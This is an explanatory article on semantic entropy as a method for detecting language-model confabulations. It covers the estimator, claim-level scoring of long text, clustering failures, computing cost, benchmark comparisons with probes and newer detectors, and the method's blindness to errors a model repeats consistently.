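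The difference is large when one meaning dominates. If Paris has probability 0.9 and London 0.1, the newer formula gives 0.33. The older one gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or 1.20, because it gives the rare answer the same weight as the main one.

Kuhn and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. This would be true if the cluster probabilities were known exactly and the average ran over the sampled answers, so that Paris typically counted nine times and London once. But the formula they printed counts each cluster once, which makes it biased. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say the old and new estimators should have the same expected value, but that the new one gave much better results.

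The formula may not account for all of the improvement between the two papers, because Farquhar and colleagues also tested newer models and fixed bugs in how the 2023 code handled tokens. Those bugs had made the earlier results much worse.

### Scoring the claims in a longer text

A paragraph makes many claims. Two biographies of the same person might agree about her birthplace and disagree about her job, so it makes little sense to ask whether they mean the same thing. Sampling each sentence again doesn't solve the problem, because the model may write about her family in one sample and her profession in the next. The samples can therefore differ in which fact comes first even when all the facts are right.

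Farquhar and colleagues get around this by turning each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer. The prompt rules out yes-no questions and tells the model not to reveal specific facts from the claim.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible, with the text up to that point in front of it.
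4. The program groups the three new answers with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy of all four.
5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

Suppose a biography says that a woman trained as a chemist, and one of the questions is what she studied at university. If the three new answers are "chemistry", "chemistry" and "physics", the original claim is grouped with the first two, giving clusters of 3 and 1 and an entropy of 0.56. If all three answers are "chemistry", the entropy is zero. Four items can produce only five different scores between 0 and 1.39, so one benefit of averaging over several questions is a finer scale.

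Including the original claim makes the score depend on what the text said. If all three new answers were "physics", the entropy would be zero without the claim and 0.56 with it. That is still fairly low for a claim that every new answer contradicts, and it is the same score as when two of the three answers support the claim.

Writing good questions is the hardest part, and Farquhar and colleagues identify it as the main source of errors. Some questions miss the obvious point of the claim. If the question about the chemist were "Where did she grow up?", the answers would be towns, none would match the claim, and the claim's score would rise even if it were not a confabulation.

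The method has two other adjustments for long text. First, it goes back to DeBERTa for entailment, with a looser rule because DeBERTa misses some genuine matches. Two answers now match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Second, it handles GPT-4's frequent refusals by giving a question the highest possible score if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". This is a crude test for expressed uncertainty, but it prevents identical refusals from looking like confident agreement.

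### Where the clusters go wrong

Everything after the sampling depends on the clusters, and the classifier can err in either direction. Farquhar and colleagues report an example of each.

One question was about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord and the correct answer depended on that difference. Merging answers like these makes the score too low. If a model generated "brain" five times and "central nervous system" five times, the entropy should be 0.69, but merging them gives zero, and the method misses the arbitrary error.

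Another question was when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The program put the year and the full date in separate clusters and predicted a confabulation, even though the answers were compatible and the reference answer gave only the year. Wording-level entropy correctly predicted no confabulation.

In the BSkyB case, the entailment test worked as designed. It separated the full date from the year because a full date entails its year, but a year does not entail a full date. The looser rule for long text would group the two, since neither contradicts the other. But it could also group "brain" with "central nervous system", because an inflammation of the brain is an inflammation of part of the central nervous system. No single level of strictness suits both questions, because the right level depends on how much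 precision the person asking needs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore strongly recommend checking real examples before relying on the method in a product.

Semantic entropy loses information even when the clusters are correct. It doesn't reflect how similar the clusters are to each other, so a five-to-five split between G12C and G12D scores the same as one between G12C and a protein with no connection to cancer. Differences in detail between answers in the same cluster are also lost. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argue that this makes the measure less effective as models write longer sentences, and they propose using the similarity between pairs of answers instead.

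Specialised material may also be harder to cluster. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* used 1,670 questions from a British postgraduate exam in obstetrics and gynaecology, and clustering succeeded on only 30% of them. The semantic entropy scores were still informative where clustering was incomplete.

### What it costs

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer. The extra computing goes into generating perhaps five answers instead of one, and then comparing them. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, from 10 pairs for five answers to 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. For small samples, the number of comparisons actually made grows more slowly, because the program compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster. Kuhn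 and colleagues found that the comparisons took little computing because DeBERTa could check a pair faster than the main model could generate one token, but a general-purpose chat model needs more computing per check.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the tenfold cost as a few extra pennies per question and compare it to having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian of Spotify consider ten samples per prompt prohibitively expensive for many practical uses, and they and others have developed cheaper versions. Both views are reasonable, since a few pennies matter little for a medical question but a lot for a service that answers millions of questions a day.

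Checking long text takes many more language model calls. Each claim requires two calls to write the questions and eighteen to answer them. The biographies that Farquhar and colleagues tested contained about seven claims each, so checking a single paragraph took around 140 calls, not counting entailment checks.

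## How well semantic entropy detected wrong answers in tests

Semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, so it is worth using only if it predicts mistakes noticeably better than methods that need less computing. The original evidence that it does comes from the 2024 *Nature* paper, in which Farquhar and colleagues compared it with three other ways of spotting a model's wrong answers.

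### The question-answering experiments

The questions came from five existing collections: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary-school arithmetic word problems). The researchers drew 400 test questions from each. Some collections supply a passage containing the answer, but they left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The error rates therefore don't apply to a system that can look things up.

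The test used six open-weight chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. Each model generated a one-sentence answer to each question at low temperature, and ten more answers at temperature 1 for the entropy calculation. GPT-4 graded only the low-temperature answer. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replied yes or no to whether the two answers meant the same thing.

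These grades cover every kind of mistake. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, that counts as a miss for semantic entropy, although Farquhar and colleagues never claimed that the method could catch such errors. A right answer counts as a false alarm if the model's answers to the same question varied in meaning. The researchers therefore describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors.

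The simplest method compared with semantic entropy was wording-level entropy, which ignores meaning. Another method, P(True), shows the model the sampled answers and the answer in question, then asks whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "true". Up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts come before the question. The last method was a trained classifier, a logistic regression that uses the model's final hidden state to predict whether the answer is right. It has to be trained on questions with graded answers, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

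The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and we line up the results from the lowest semantic entropy to the highest:

right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. That happens to match what Farquhar and colleagues measured for semantic entropy, averaged over all 30 combinations of model and question set:

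| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model, P(True) | 0.698 |
| Wording-level entropy | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's lead was steady across the model families and sizes, with scores between 0.78 and 0.81. The paper gives no error bars for these averages, on the grounds that agreement across question sets is a better guide to how much the results vary. The averages draw on 12,000 graded answers, so a gap of 0.09 is unlikely to be due to chance.

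The classifier performed worse when the researchers trained it on one question set and tested it on another. In real use, the questions usually differ from the training set in this way. P(True) seemed to improve as the models got larger, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive when used with very capable models.

They also infer that arbitrary errors are a principal category of the mistakes models make, because a method aimed only at arbitrary errors beat the classifier, which can in principle learn to spot errors of any kind. This evidence is suggestive at best. A simple classifier trained on a few hundred questions may be a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't measure what share of the wrong answers would change on resampling.

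### Refusing the most doubtful questions

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers. Rejection accuracy is the system's accuracy on the questions that remain after it refuses those with the highest scores. Someone running a question-answering service can use it to see how much declining the riskiest questions improves accuracy.

In the example above, the model is right on 6 of 10 questions. Refusing from the high-entropy end gives:

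| Questions refused | Answers left | Right answers left | Rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The first two refusals remove two mistakes and no right answers. The next two remove one mistake and one right answer. Further refusals lower accuracy because the remaining mistake has low entropy, so they remove only right answers.

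To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, Farquhar and colleagues used the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC), which is roughly the average rejection accuracy over all cut-offs. For the ten answers here it is 0.78. A detector that ranked them at random would average 0.60, and a perfect one, which put all four mistakes last, would score 0.89. Even the perfect detector falls short of 1 because four of the answers are wrong, so AURAC depends on the quality of the model as well as the detector. Semantic entropy had the highest average on this measure too.

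### The biography experiment

For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage online. They chose these people because famous people would have been too easy for the model, and claims about entirely obscure people would have been hard to check.

GPT-4 then split the biographies into 150 factual claims. The researchers reviewed the splits, agreed with all of them, and labelled each claim true or false by hand. They found 45 false claims, or 30%.

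The detector was the question-by-question version of semantic entropy for long text. The researchers couldn't run wording-level entropy or the trained classifier because they lacked access to GPT-4's token probabilities and hidden states, so they compared the detector with two other methods. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, a form of P(True), asked the question ten times while showing the regenerated answers, and used the share of yes answers as its score.

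Semantic entropy beat both other methods on AUROC and AURAC, by what Farquhar and colleagues call a substantial margin. It also gave the best accuracy when the system rejected fewer than 20% of the claims. When the system rejected more, P(True) was slightly more accurate. Accuracy was 70% with no claims rejected, and a perfect detector that rejected 30 of the 150 claims would raise it to 87.5%.

The result matters because GPT-4 was far more capable than the other six models, and because people judged the claims. But 45 false claims from 21 biographies is a small sample, and claims about the same person are not independent. The experiment is decent evidence that the method can work on paragraphs, but we can't learn much from it about how large the method's advantage is.

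### One language model judging another

The experiments used GPT-3.5 to sort the sampled sentences into meaning clusters and GPT-4 to grade the answers. In a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper, Karin Verspoor objected to using one language model to judge another. The judging model may have the same faults as the model it is checking.

The Oxford group replies that comparing meanings is easier than answering the question. This reply is good but limited. It also applies to the grading, since GPT-4 had the reference answer and didn't need to know anything about the subject.

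It doesn't deal with mistakes that the clustering and the grader share, though. In the question about encephalitis, the clustering wrongly merged "brain" with "central nervous system". If the grader made the same mistake, it would mark a wrong answer as right, and the two errors would appear in the results as a success for the detector.

There are three reasons to think this didn't create the main finding. First, Farquhar and colleagues compared both judges with human ratings and report good agreement. Second, people labelled the biography claims. Third, Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify later got AUROCs in a similar range without using a chat model as the grader. They marked an answer right if its word overlap with the reference answer was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

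The Oxford group preferred GPT-4 for grading full sentences because word overlap has its own faults. A long, correct sentence shares only a small fraction of its words with a two-word reference answer, so the rule would mark it wrong. But these faults are different from those of a chat model used as a grader, and semantic entropy still predicted errors when word overlap was used instead.

### Predicting the score in one pass

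The ten extra answers account for most of the cost, and the Oxford group soon looked for a way to do without them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) starts from the idea that a model's hidden states may already reflect how much its answers would vary. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. Training one takes four steps:

1. The model answers a question by greedy decoding, and the program stores the hidden state near the end of the answer.
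2. The model gives ten more answers at temperature 1, and the program computes their semantic entropy.
3. The program labels each question "high" or "low", using the threshold that splits the scores into the two tightest groups.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the stored hidden state.

The researchers used 1,000 or 2,000 training examples, depending on the experiment. Training requires no answer key, because the labels record only how much the model's answers varied. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer and almost no extra computing. Another version, which was only slightly less accurate, uses the hidden state at the end of the question, so a system could decline to answer before generating any text.

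The probes distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. Some of the best scores overstate the probes' ability. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have so few possible answers, and the researchers suspect that for Llama 2 7B the probe was largely recognising the type of question.

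In a more reassuring check, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it was trained without passages.

The obvious alternative to an entropy probe for predicting wrong answers is a probe trained directly on right and wrong labels. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar question sets. On question sets that neither had seen in training, the entropy probes were better by 2 to 10 AUROC points (a point is 0.01) on average, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics the model is good at in one question set, which doesn't help it with another.

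The probes did not match full semantic entropy, however. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared the two on TriviaQA. Averaged over several models, semantic entropy scored 0.826 and its probe 0.745. Another single-pass probe scored 0.801, so predicting entropy is not necessarily the best way to use hidden states. The probability of the answer's own words, the signal that needs the least computation, scored 0.646.

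A loss of 0.08 is a lot for a medical service but may be acceptable for a search box. Probes also need access to the model's hidden states, which customers of a closed model normally don't have.

### Getting more from fewer samples

Ciosek and colleagues kept the sampling but tried to extract more information from each answer. Their method is Bayesian: it starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it as evidence arrives. Counting treats the frequencies in the sample as the model's true probabilities, so two answers with the same meaning give an entropy of zero. But a model that gives one meaning 70% of the time and another 30% of the time will still produce two matching answers more than half the time.

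The Bayesian estimate averages the entropy over all the ways the model might divide its answers among meanings, giving more weight to those that better fit the sample. Suppose there are only two possible meanings, and every split between them is equally likely beforehand. After two answers that agree, the estimate is 0.46 nats. After ten, it is 0.25, and it approaches zero only as more agreeing answers are added.

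The method also uses the probability of each sampled sentence. If the model gave a sentence a probability of 0.97, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.97, and with two possible meanings the entropy can't be more than about 0.13. The method can therefore narrow down the entropy from a single answer, which counting can't do. Since nobody knows in advance how many meanings a question allows, the program estimates the likely number from 200 training questions.

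The program can also keep drawing answers until the estimate is no longer uncertain, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on four of the five question sets from the *Nature* paper, leaving out BioASQ. The method needed 41% fewer samples on average to reach the same AUROC. Averaging their results for fixed sample sizes over the twelve combinations of model and question set shows where the benefit lies:

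| Answers sampled | Bayesian estimate | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The advantage is large with one or two answers and nearly gone with five. Two answers with the Bayesian method are almost as good as five with counting. The method loses less accuracy than the probe, but it also saves less computing, and it requires sentence probabilities that some providers don't release. With two answers from the Mistral model, P(True) did better than the Bayesian method on the Google questions, and the plain probability of the answer did better on SQuAD.

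While preparing these tests, the Spotify researchers found and fixed two bugs in the code for the *Nature* paper. One occasionally put identical answers into different clusters, and the other sometimes let the sentence probabilities add up to more than one. They describe the first as rare, and their AUROCs for ordinary semantic entropy are close to the original ones, so the bugs don't seem to have affected the original results much.

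### Languages with less training data

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. Language models know less in languages that are scarce in their training data, so people need a detector most in those languages, but it could also fail there. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested whether this happens, using four open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some questions asked for capitals, countries or official languages. Others, in every language except Urdu, were multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities.

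The models did much worse outside English. Their average accuracy on questions about capitals was 77% in English, 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. The detectors' performance usually fell less. The largest model, a version of Llama, was 55 points less accurate on capitals in Urdu than in English, while the AUROC of semantic entropy changed by only about 2 points.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors are fairly robust, but comparing changes in AUROC with changes in accuracy makes the detectors look better than they are, because accuracy can fall to zero while a detector is already useless at an AUROC of 0.5. For the three smaller models, the ratios in the study imply that semantic entropy's AUROC on Urdu capitals changed by 0.14 to 0.16. A drop of that size from 0.80 would bring a detector about halfway to guessing.

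In every language, semantic entropy did worse than classifiers that took the model's internal activations as input. These classifiers had learned from labelled right and wrong answers in the same language and on the same kind of question, which gave them an important advantage. When the researchers trained them only in English, their AUROC fell sharply. For the version that used attention outputs, it dropped from about 0.80 in English to roughly 0.52 on Urdu capitals, barely better than guessing. Training on all five languages together restored most of the loss. A classifier is probably the better choice for someone with labelled answers in Urdu, but there is still a strong case for a method that needs no training, such as semantic entropy, in a language with no labels at all.

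This study also used a version of semantic entropy that clustered answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, whereas the original tests whether each answer entails the other. Two answers that differ in one crucial word can have very similar representations, so the program may merge them. The grading was imperfect too, because it marked an answer wrong unless it contained the exact reference text, which penalised alternative spellings of place names outside English.

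### Comparisons with newer detectors

Semantic entropy's rank in 2026 depends heavily on who tests it and on what. Its best result is in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, where it was the strongest single method by all four measures on TriviaQA and BioASQ, which the *Nature* paper also used in its tests. Every method did substantially worse on a harder set of medical questions.

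*BEACON* (2026) reports the opposite result. Semantic entropy scored only 0.595 on its benchmark, compared with 0.825 for the best run of the paper's own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals. We would expect 31 signals together to do better than one, and researchers introducing a new method have little reason to tune the old one. Still, the low score suggests that semantic entropy won't reach 0.79 on every set of questions.

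Semantic entropy's worst result comes from *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which ran six detectors on 600 answers from four small models of about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy gave higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, the opposite of what it should do. Self-evaluation did best, with a score of 0.688, and a check of whether five answers made the same claims came second with 0.638.

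This result is tentative because the study is small and hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37 between its three subject areas. If the area with the fewest errors also produced the most varied answers, pooling the areas could reverse the ranking even if the detector worked within each one. Models this small may also vary their wording and content so much that the clusters mean little. Either way, anyone who wants to use semantic entropy on a very small model should test it there first.

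P(True), which asks the model about its own answer, has become more competitive with semantic entropy, as Farquhar and colleagues expected. In the Spotify tests, it averaged 0.45 on Llama 2 7B, which is worse than guessing. On the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model it averaged 0.73, close to the 0.76 for semantic entropy counted from five samples. This higher score comes from only one model, but it is consistent with the trend in the *Nature* paper.

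Much of the newer work builds on semantic entropy. Some methods replace the clusters with degrees of similarity between answers, as Nguyen and colleagues proposed. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds the token probabilities of the same sampled answers, so the model doesn't have to generate more. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark meant to compare detectors under the same conditions, includes semantic entropy but uses a different model for the entailment test. The multilingual study clusters answers by similarity. "Semantic entropy" therefore now refers to several slightly different methods, which may explain some of the disagreement between their scores.

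Semantic entropy is still among the best choices for short factual answers when there are no labelled examples and there is computing power to spare. A trained classifier can beat it when labelled answers and access to the model's internals are available, at least on questions like those the classifier was trained on.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the narrow range of models tested. Apart from the 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote the biographies, the models in the Oxford, Spotify, multilingual and HalluScan tests were all open-weight systems with at most 70 billion parameters, and none is newer than early 2025. The standard questions are also becoming too easy. In the experiments with probes, Llama 3 70B answered 88.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so there were few mistakes to detect, and a current frontier model would probably make fewer.

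## Wrong answers that the model repeats every time

Semantic entropy can only detect errors whose meaning changes from one sample to the next. A wrong answer that keeps the same meaning every time gets the same score as an equally consistent correct answer. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, which announced the *Nature* paper in June 2024, Farquhar warned, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He thought the most dangerous AI failures were confident and systematic ones like these.

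### Why the score is zero

If a model answers the Sotorasib question with "KRAS G12D" ten times out of ten, the only meaning cluster has a probability of 1:

H = −(1 × ln 1) = 0

Weighting the answers by their token probabilities doesn't help. If each of the ten answers has a length-normalised probability of 0.5, the cluster's sum is 5. The program divides this by the total for all clusters, which is also 5, and gets 1. If each answer has a probability of 0.9, the program divides 9 by 9 and also gets 1, so the result doesn't show that the model was less sure in the first case.

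Zero is the lowest possible score, so a threshold low enough to flag these errors would flag every question. Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives another answer. Ten samples all agree about 35% of the time when a wrong answer has a probability of 90%, and about 90% of the time when its probability is 99%.

We can also work out how much these errors limit the AUROC. When a wrong answer and a right answer both score zero, the pair counts as half a success. The best case for the detector is that every right answer scores zero. If *f* is the share of wrong answers that also score zero, then

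highest possible AUROC = (1 − f) × 1 + f × 0.5 = 1 − f/2

If half of the wrong answers are unanimous, semantic entropy can't score above 0.75, however well it handles the rest.

### How often the samples agree on an error

*From Tokens to Semantics*, a September 2026 study by researchers at the bank BNY, measured this share on seven datasets. It tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, sampling ten answers per question at temperature 1 by default and twenty in some tests on images of cheques.

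Of the questions that produced a hallucination, between 39% (on AmbigQA) and 99% (on a set of financial summaries) had answers that all fell into one cluster. At those rates, the highest possible AUROC is about 0.8 on AmbigQA and 0.5 on the summaries. The study gives one percentage per dataset, so the rate for any single model could be different.

AmbigQA consists of questions with more than one valid answer. For example, the accepted answers to how many jurors sit in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Answers to such questions vary, which probably explains why fewer of the errors were unanimous. But right answers vary too, and semantic entropy scored only 0.63 on AmbigQA with GPT-4.1-mini.

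The financial summaries were designed to be the hardest case. A language model wrote fictional reports of about 500 words, most of them meant to cause errors in summaries. Some placed similar company names close together or used similar figures, such as 3.2% and 3.7%. Others put a "not" in a subordinate clause or told events out of order. A summary counted as hallucinated if either of two checks by GPT-4.1 found an unsupported claim. According to the study, a model can swap a name or a figure in such a summary while the overall meaning stays the same, and it generates the wrong detail with high confidence.

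The clustering method probably raised the figure too. Like Datta and colleagues, the researchers grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, called embeddings, instead of testing for entailment. Two paragraphs that differ only in one percentage could share a cluster even though they contradict each other, so some of the 99% may be errors that did change between samples.

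One result supports this suspicion. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, semantic entropy scored 0.49, while a measure that uses degrees of similarity instead of clusters scored 0.75. There was no such improvement for the other three models, so clustering can't be the whole explanation. The question-by-question version of semantic entropy for long text would have been a fairer test, because it checks each claim separately.

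In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers to questions on which all the sampled answers agreed. Their results imply that about 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 25% on TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the shares were 23% and 14%.

These percentages are not comparable with BNY's. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its answers are unanimous on 60 of those and on 800 of the other 900. Semantic entropy is then zero for 60% of the errors, but only 7% of the unanimous answers are wrong (60 of 860). BNY's figures correspond to the 60%, which matters when counting missed errors. Those of Ma and colleagues correspond to the 7%, which matters when deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers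 to the Chinese questions were wrong.

### Popular misconceptions

Consistent errors should be especially common on popular misconceptions, such as the Great Wall myth. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to bring out such beliefs. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on it with five samples per question and found an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60 on four models, including 0.58 on Qwen2-7B.

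Cho and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct from the hidden state at the end of the answer. On the same four models, the probes scored from 0.80 for GPT-2 to 0.94 for Qwen2-7B. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, so length alone doesn't explain the probes' scores. They conclude that the hidden states contain information about correctness that doesn't reach the output.

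The gap looks larger than it should, for three reasons:

- **Labels.** The probes learned from right and wrong answers to other TruthfulQA questions, while semantic entropy needs no labels. When the researchers moved the probes to other sets of factual questions, the average score for Qwen2-7B fell from 0.90 to 0.69. For the smallest GPT-2 it fell to 0.51, which is guessing.
- **Supplied answers.** The probes judged answers that came with the dataset. A model's own mistakes may be harder to recognise.
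- **Ties.** Semantic entropy gives one score to a question. If the test applied that score to both the right and the wrong answers supplied for the question, they would tie, which would pull the result towards 0.5 whatever the model did.

Semantic entropy's low score on misconceptions is expected, but we can't conclude much from the exact figure. A version of the method that needs less compute won't solve the problem either. Cho and colleagues report that probes trained to predict semantic entropy, instead of correctness, failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

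### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that a model that repeats a wrong answer has often learned the right one. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real searches.

They first asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. If all six answers were correct, they counted the model as knowing the answer. The model knew the answers to about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% of the others. They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt. Some prompts included an instruction to be accurate, some were written in the voice of a nervous user, and one contained typos and described a test that the student only needed to pass.

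Changing the prompt produced wrong answers to about 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of the known search questions. Even prompts that demanded accuracy had this effect. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, which the dataset marks as correct. When the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses, its answer changed to the Arctic fox.

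To check that the model had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed in all six attempts. This reasonably supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

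The errors that matter most for semantic entropy are the ones the model makes with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues call these "certainty misalignment" and put their frequency at 9% to 43%. This is probably a share of the errors made despite knowing the answer. It can't be a share of all the known questions, since at most 14% of those were answered wrongly.

Changing the prompt can therefore expose an error that changing the random seed does not. A model may answer "Arctic fox" every time under one prompt, which gives a semantic entropy of zero, but answer "polar bear" under another. Kim and colleagues base their definition of a persistent error on this difference. However, Simhi and colleagues found that high-certainty errors were more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations, so rewording the question will be least effective at exposing the errors that resampling also misses.

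Asking a different model may work better. When two models had both learned the answer to a question, they seldom made the same mistake on it.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, a false statement can make the next one look certain. Suppose a biography includes the false statement that a woman studied physics. When the model then describes her career, most samples may agree that she worked in a physics laboratory, because they all build on that false statement.

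Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in long factual answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After checking the claims against the web, Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in each run of false claims with the ones that came directly after it. The later claims had lower semantic entropy in every model:

| Model size (parameters) | First false claim | False claims that follow it | Drop |
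|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

The later claims were also far more numerous, at 10,900 compared with 2,858. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely, although that model made fewer false claims overall.

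Chakrabarti overstates the result by calling semantic entropy "blind" to the later claims, since their scores are lower but not zero. The comparison also covers only false claims. If true claims late in an answer have lower entropy too, a detector could still rank the false ones above them. The work is a single-author preprint and the finding needs to be replicated, but the mechanism is plausible. It bears on any method in which the model is asked about a claim with the earlier text in its context, including the long-text version of semantic entropy.

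### Putting token probabilities back

Since semantic entropy discards the model's confidence in a unanimous answer, an obvious repair is to use the token probabilities as well. *From Tokens to Semantics* introduces a measure called TopK, which needs no labelled answers, and computes it from the samples already drawn. It has two parts:

TopK = average token entropy + variance of the answers' average log-probabilities

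The token entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the most likely tokens (up to five) at each position. The variance measures how much the model's confidence differed between answers.

The correct answer to one question in the study was "December 15, 2022", but a model answered "December 15, 2021". Clustering by embeddings may treat those two dates as the same answer. But if the model gave similar probabilities to both last digits, the token entropy at that position would be high.

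TopK catches some of the missed errors. Among questions with a single cluster, the typical hallucination had a higher TopK score than the typical right answer on six of the seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations scored lower than the median right answer. Chance alone would give 50%, so TopK worked fairly well on the best dataset and not at all on the worst.

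The researchers also combined the two kinds of evidence. A method called Gated uses semantic entropy when there are several clusters and switches to a classifier based on token probabilities when there is only one. Another, called Stacked, gives both kinds of evidence to one classifier for every question. Both need labelled examples of right and wrong answers. These are the AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini, using one of three versions of Stacked:

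| Dataset | Questions | Semantic entropy | TopK | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 200 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| AmbigQA | 198 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 199 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD, with the passage supplied | 200 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Long documents | 30 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
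| Financial summaries | 171 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Semantic entropy does little better than guessing on most of these tasks, far below its average of 0.79 in the *Nature* paper. The models, questions and clustering differ, so this is not a failed replication. On SQuAD, for instance, Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that contain the answers.

The combined classifier helps a lot on some datasets, but part of its success may not carry over to other tasks. On SQuAD, it relied most on answer length, which may only reflect that dataset's format. Some version of Stacked came first or tied for first in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. No leading method clearly beat all its rivals once the researchers allowed for chance. The financial summaries remained hard for nearly every method.

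### Semantic Energy

Token probabilities also leave out some information, because they depend only on the differences between the scores the model gives to tokens, called logits. Two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 have probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two tokens with logits of 12 and 10.

Ma and colleagues argue that the size of the logits is worth keeping, because earlier research found that logits tend to be higher on inputs that resemble the training data. Their method, Semantic Energy, samples and clusters the answers as usual but replaces the entropy calculation. For a cluster C and *n* sampled answers,

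energy of C = −(1/n) × Σ (average logit of the tokens in each answer in C)

Lower energy means a more reliable answer. Suppose a model gives five matching answers to each of two questions, with an average logit of 30 on the first and 12 on the second. Semantic entropy is zero for both, but their energies are −30 and −12, so the method treats the second answer as riskier.

On questions where all the answers agreed, semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.50. Semantic Energy raised it to between 0.59 and 0.67, depending on the model and the dataset. Across all questions, including those where the answers differed in meaning, the gain was 0.03 to 0.06.

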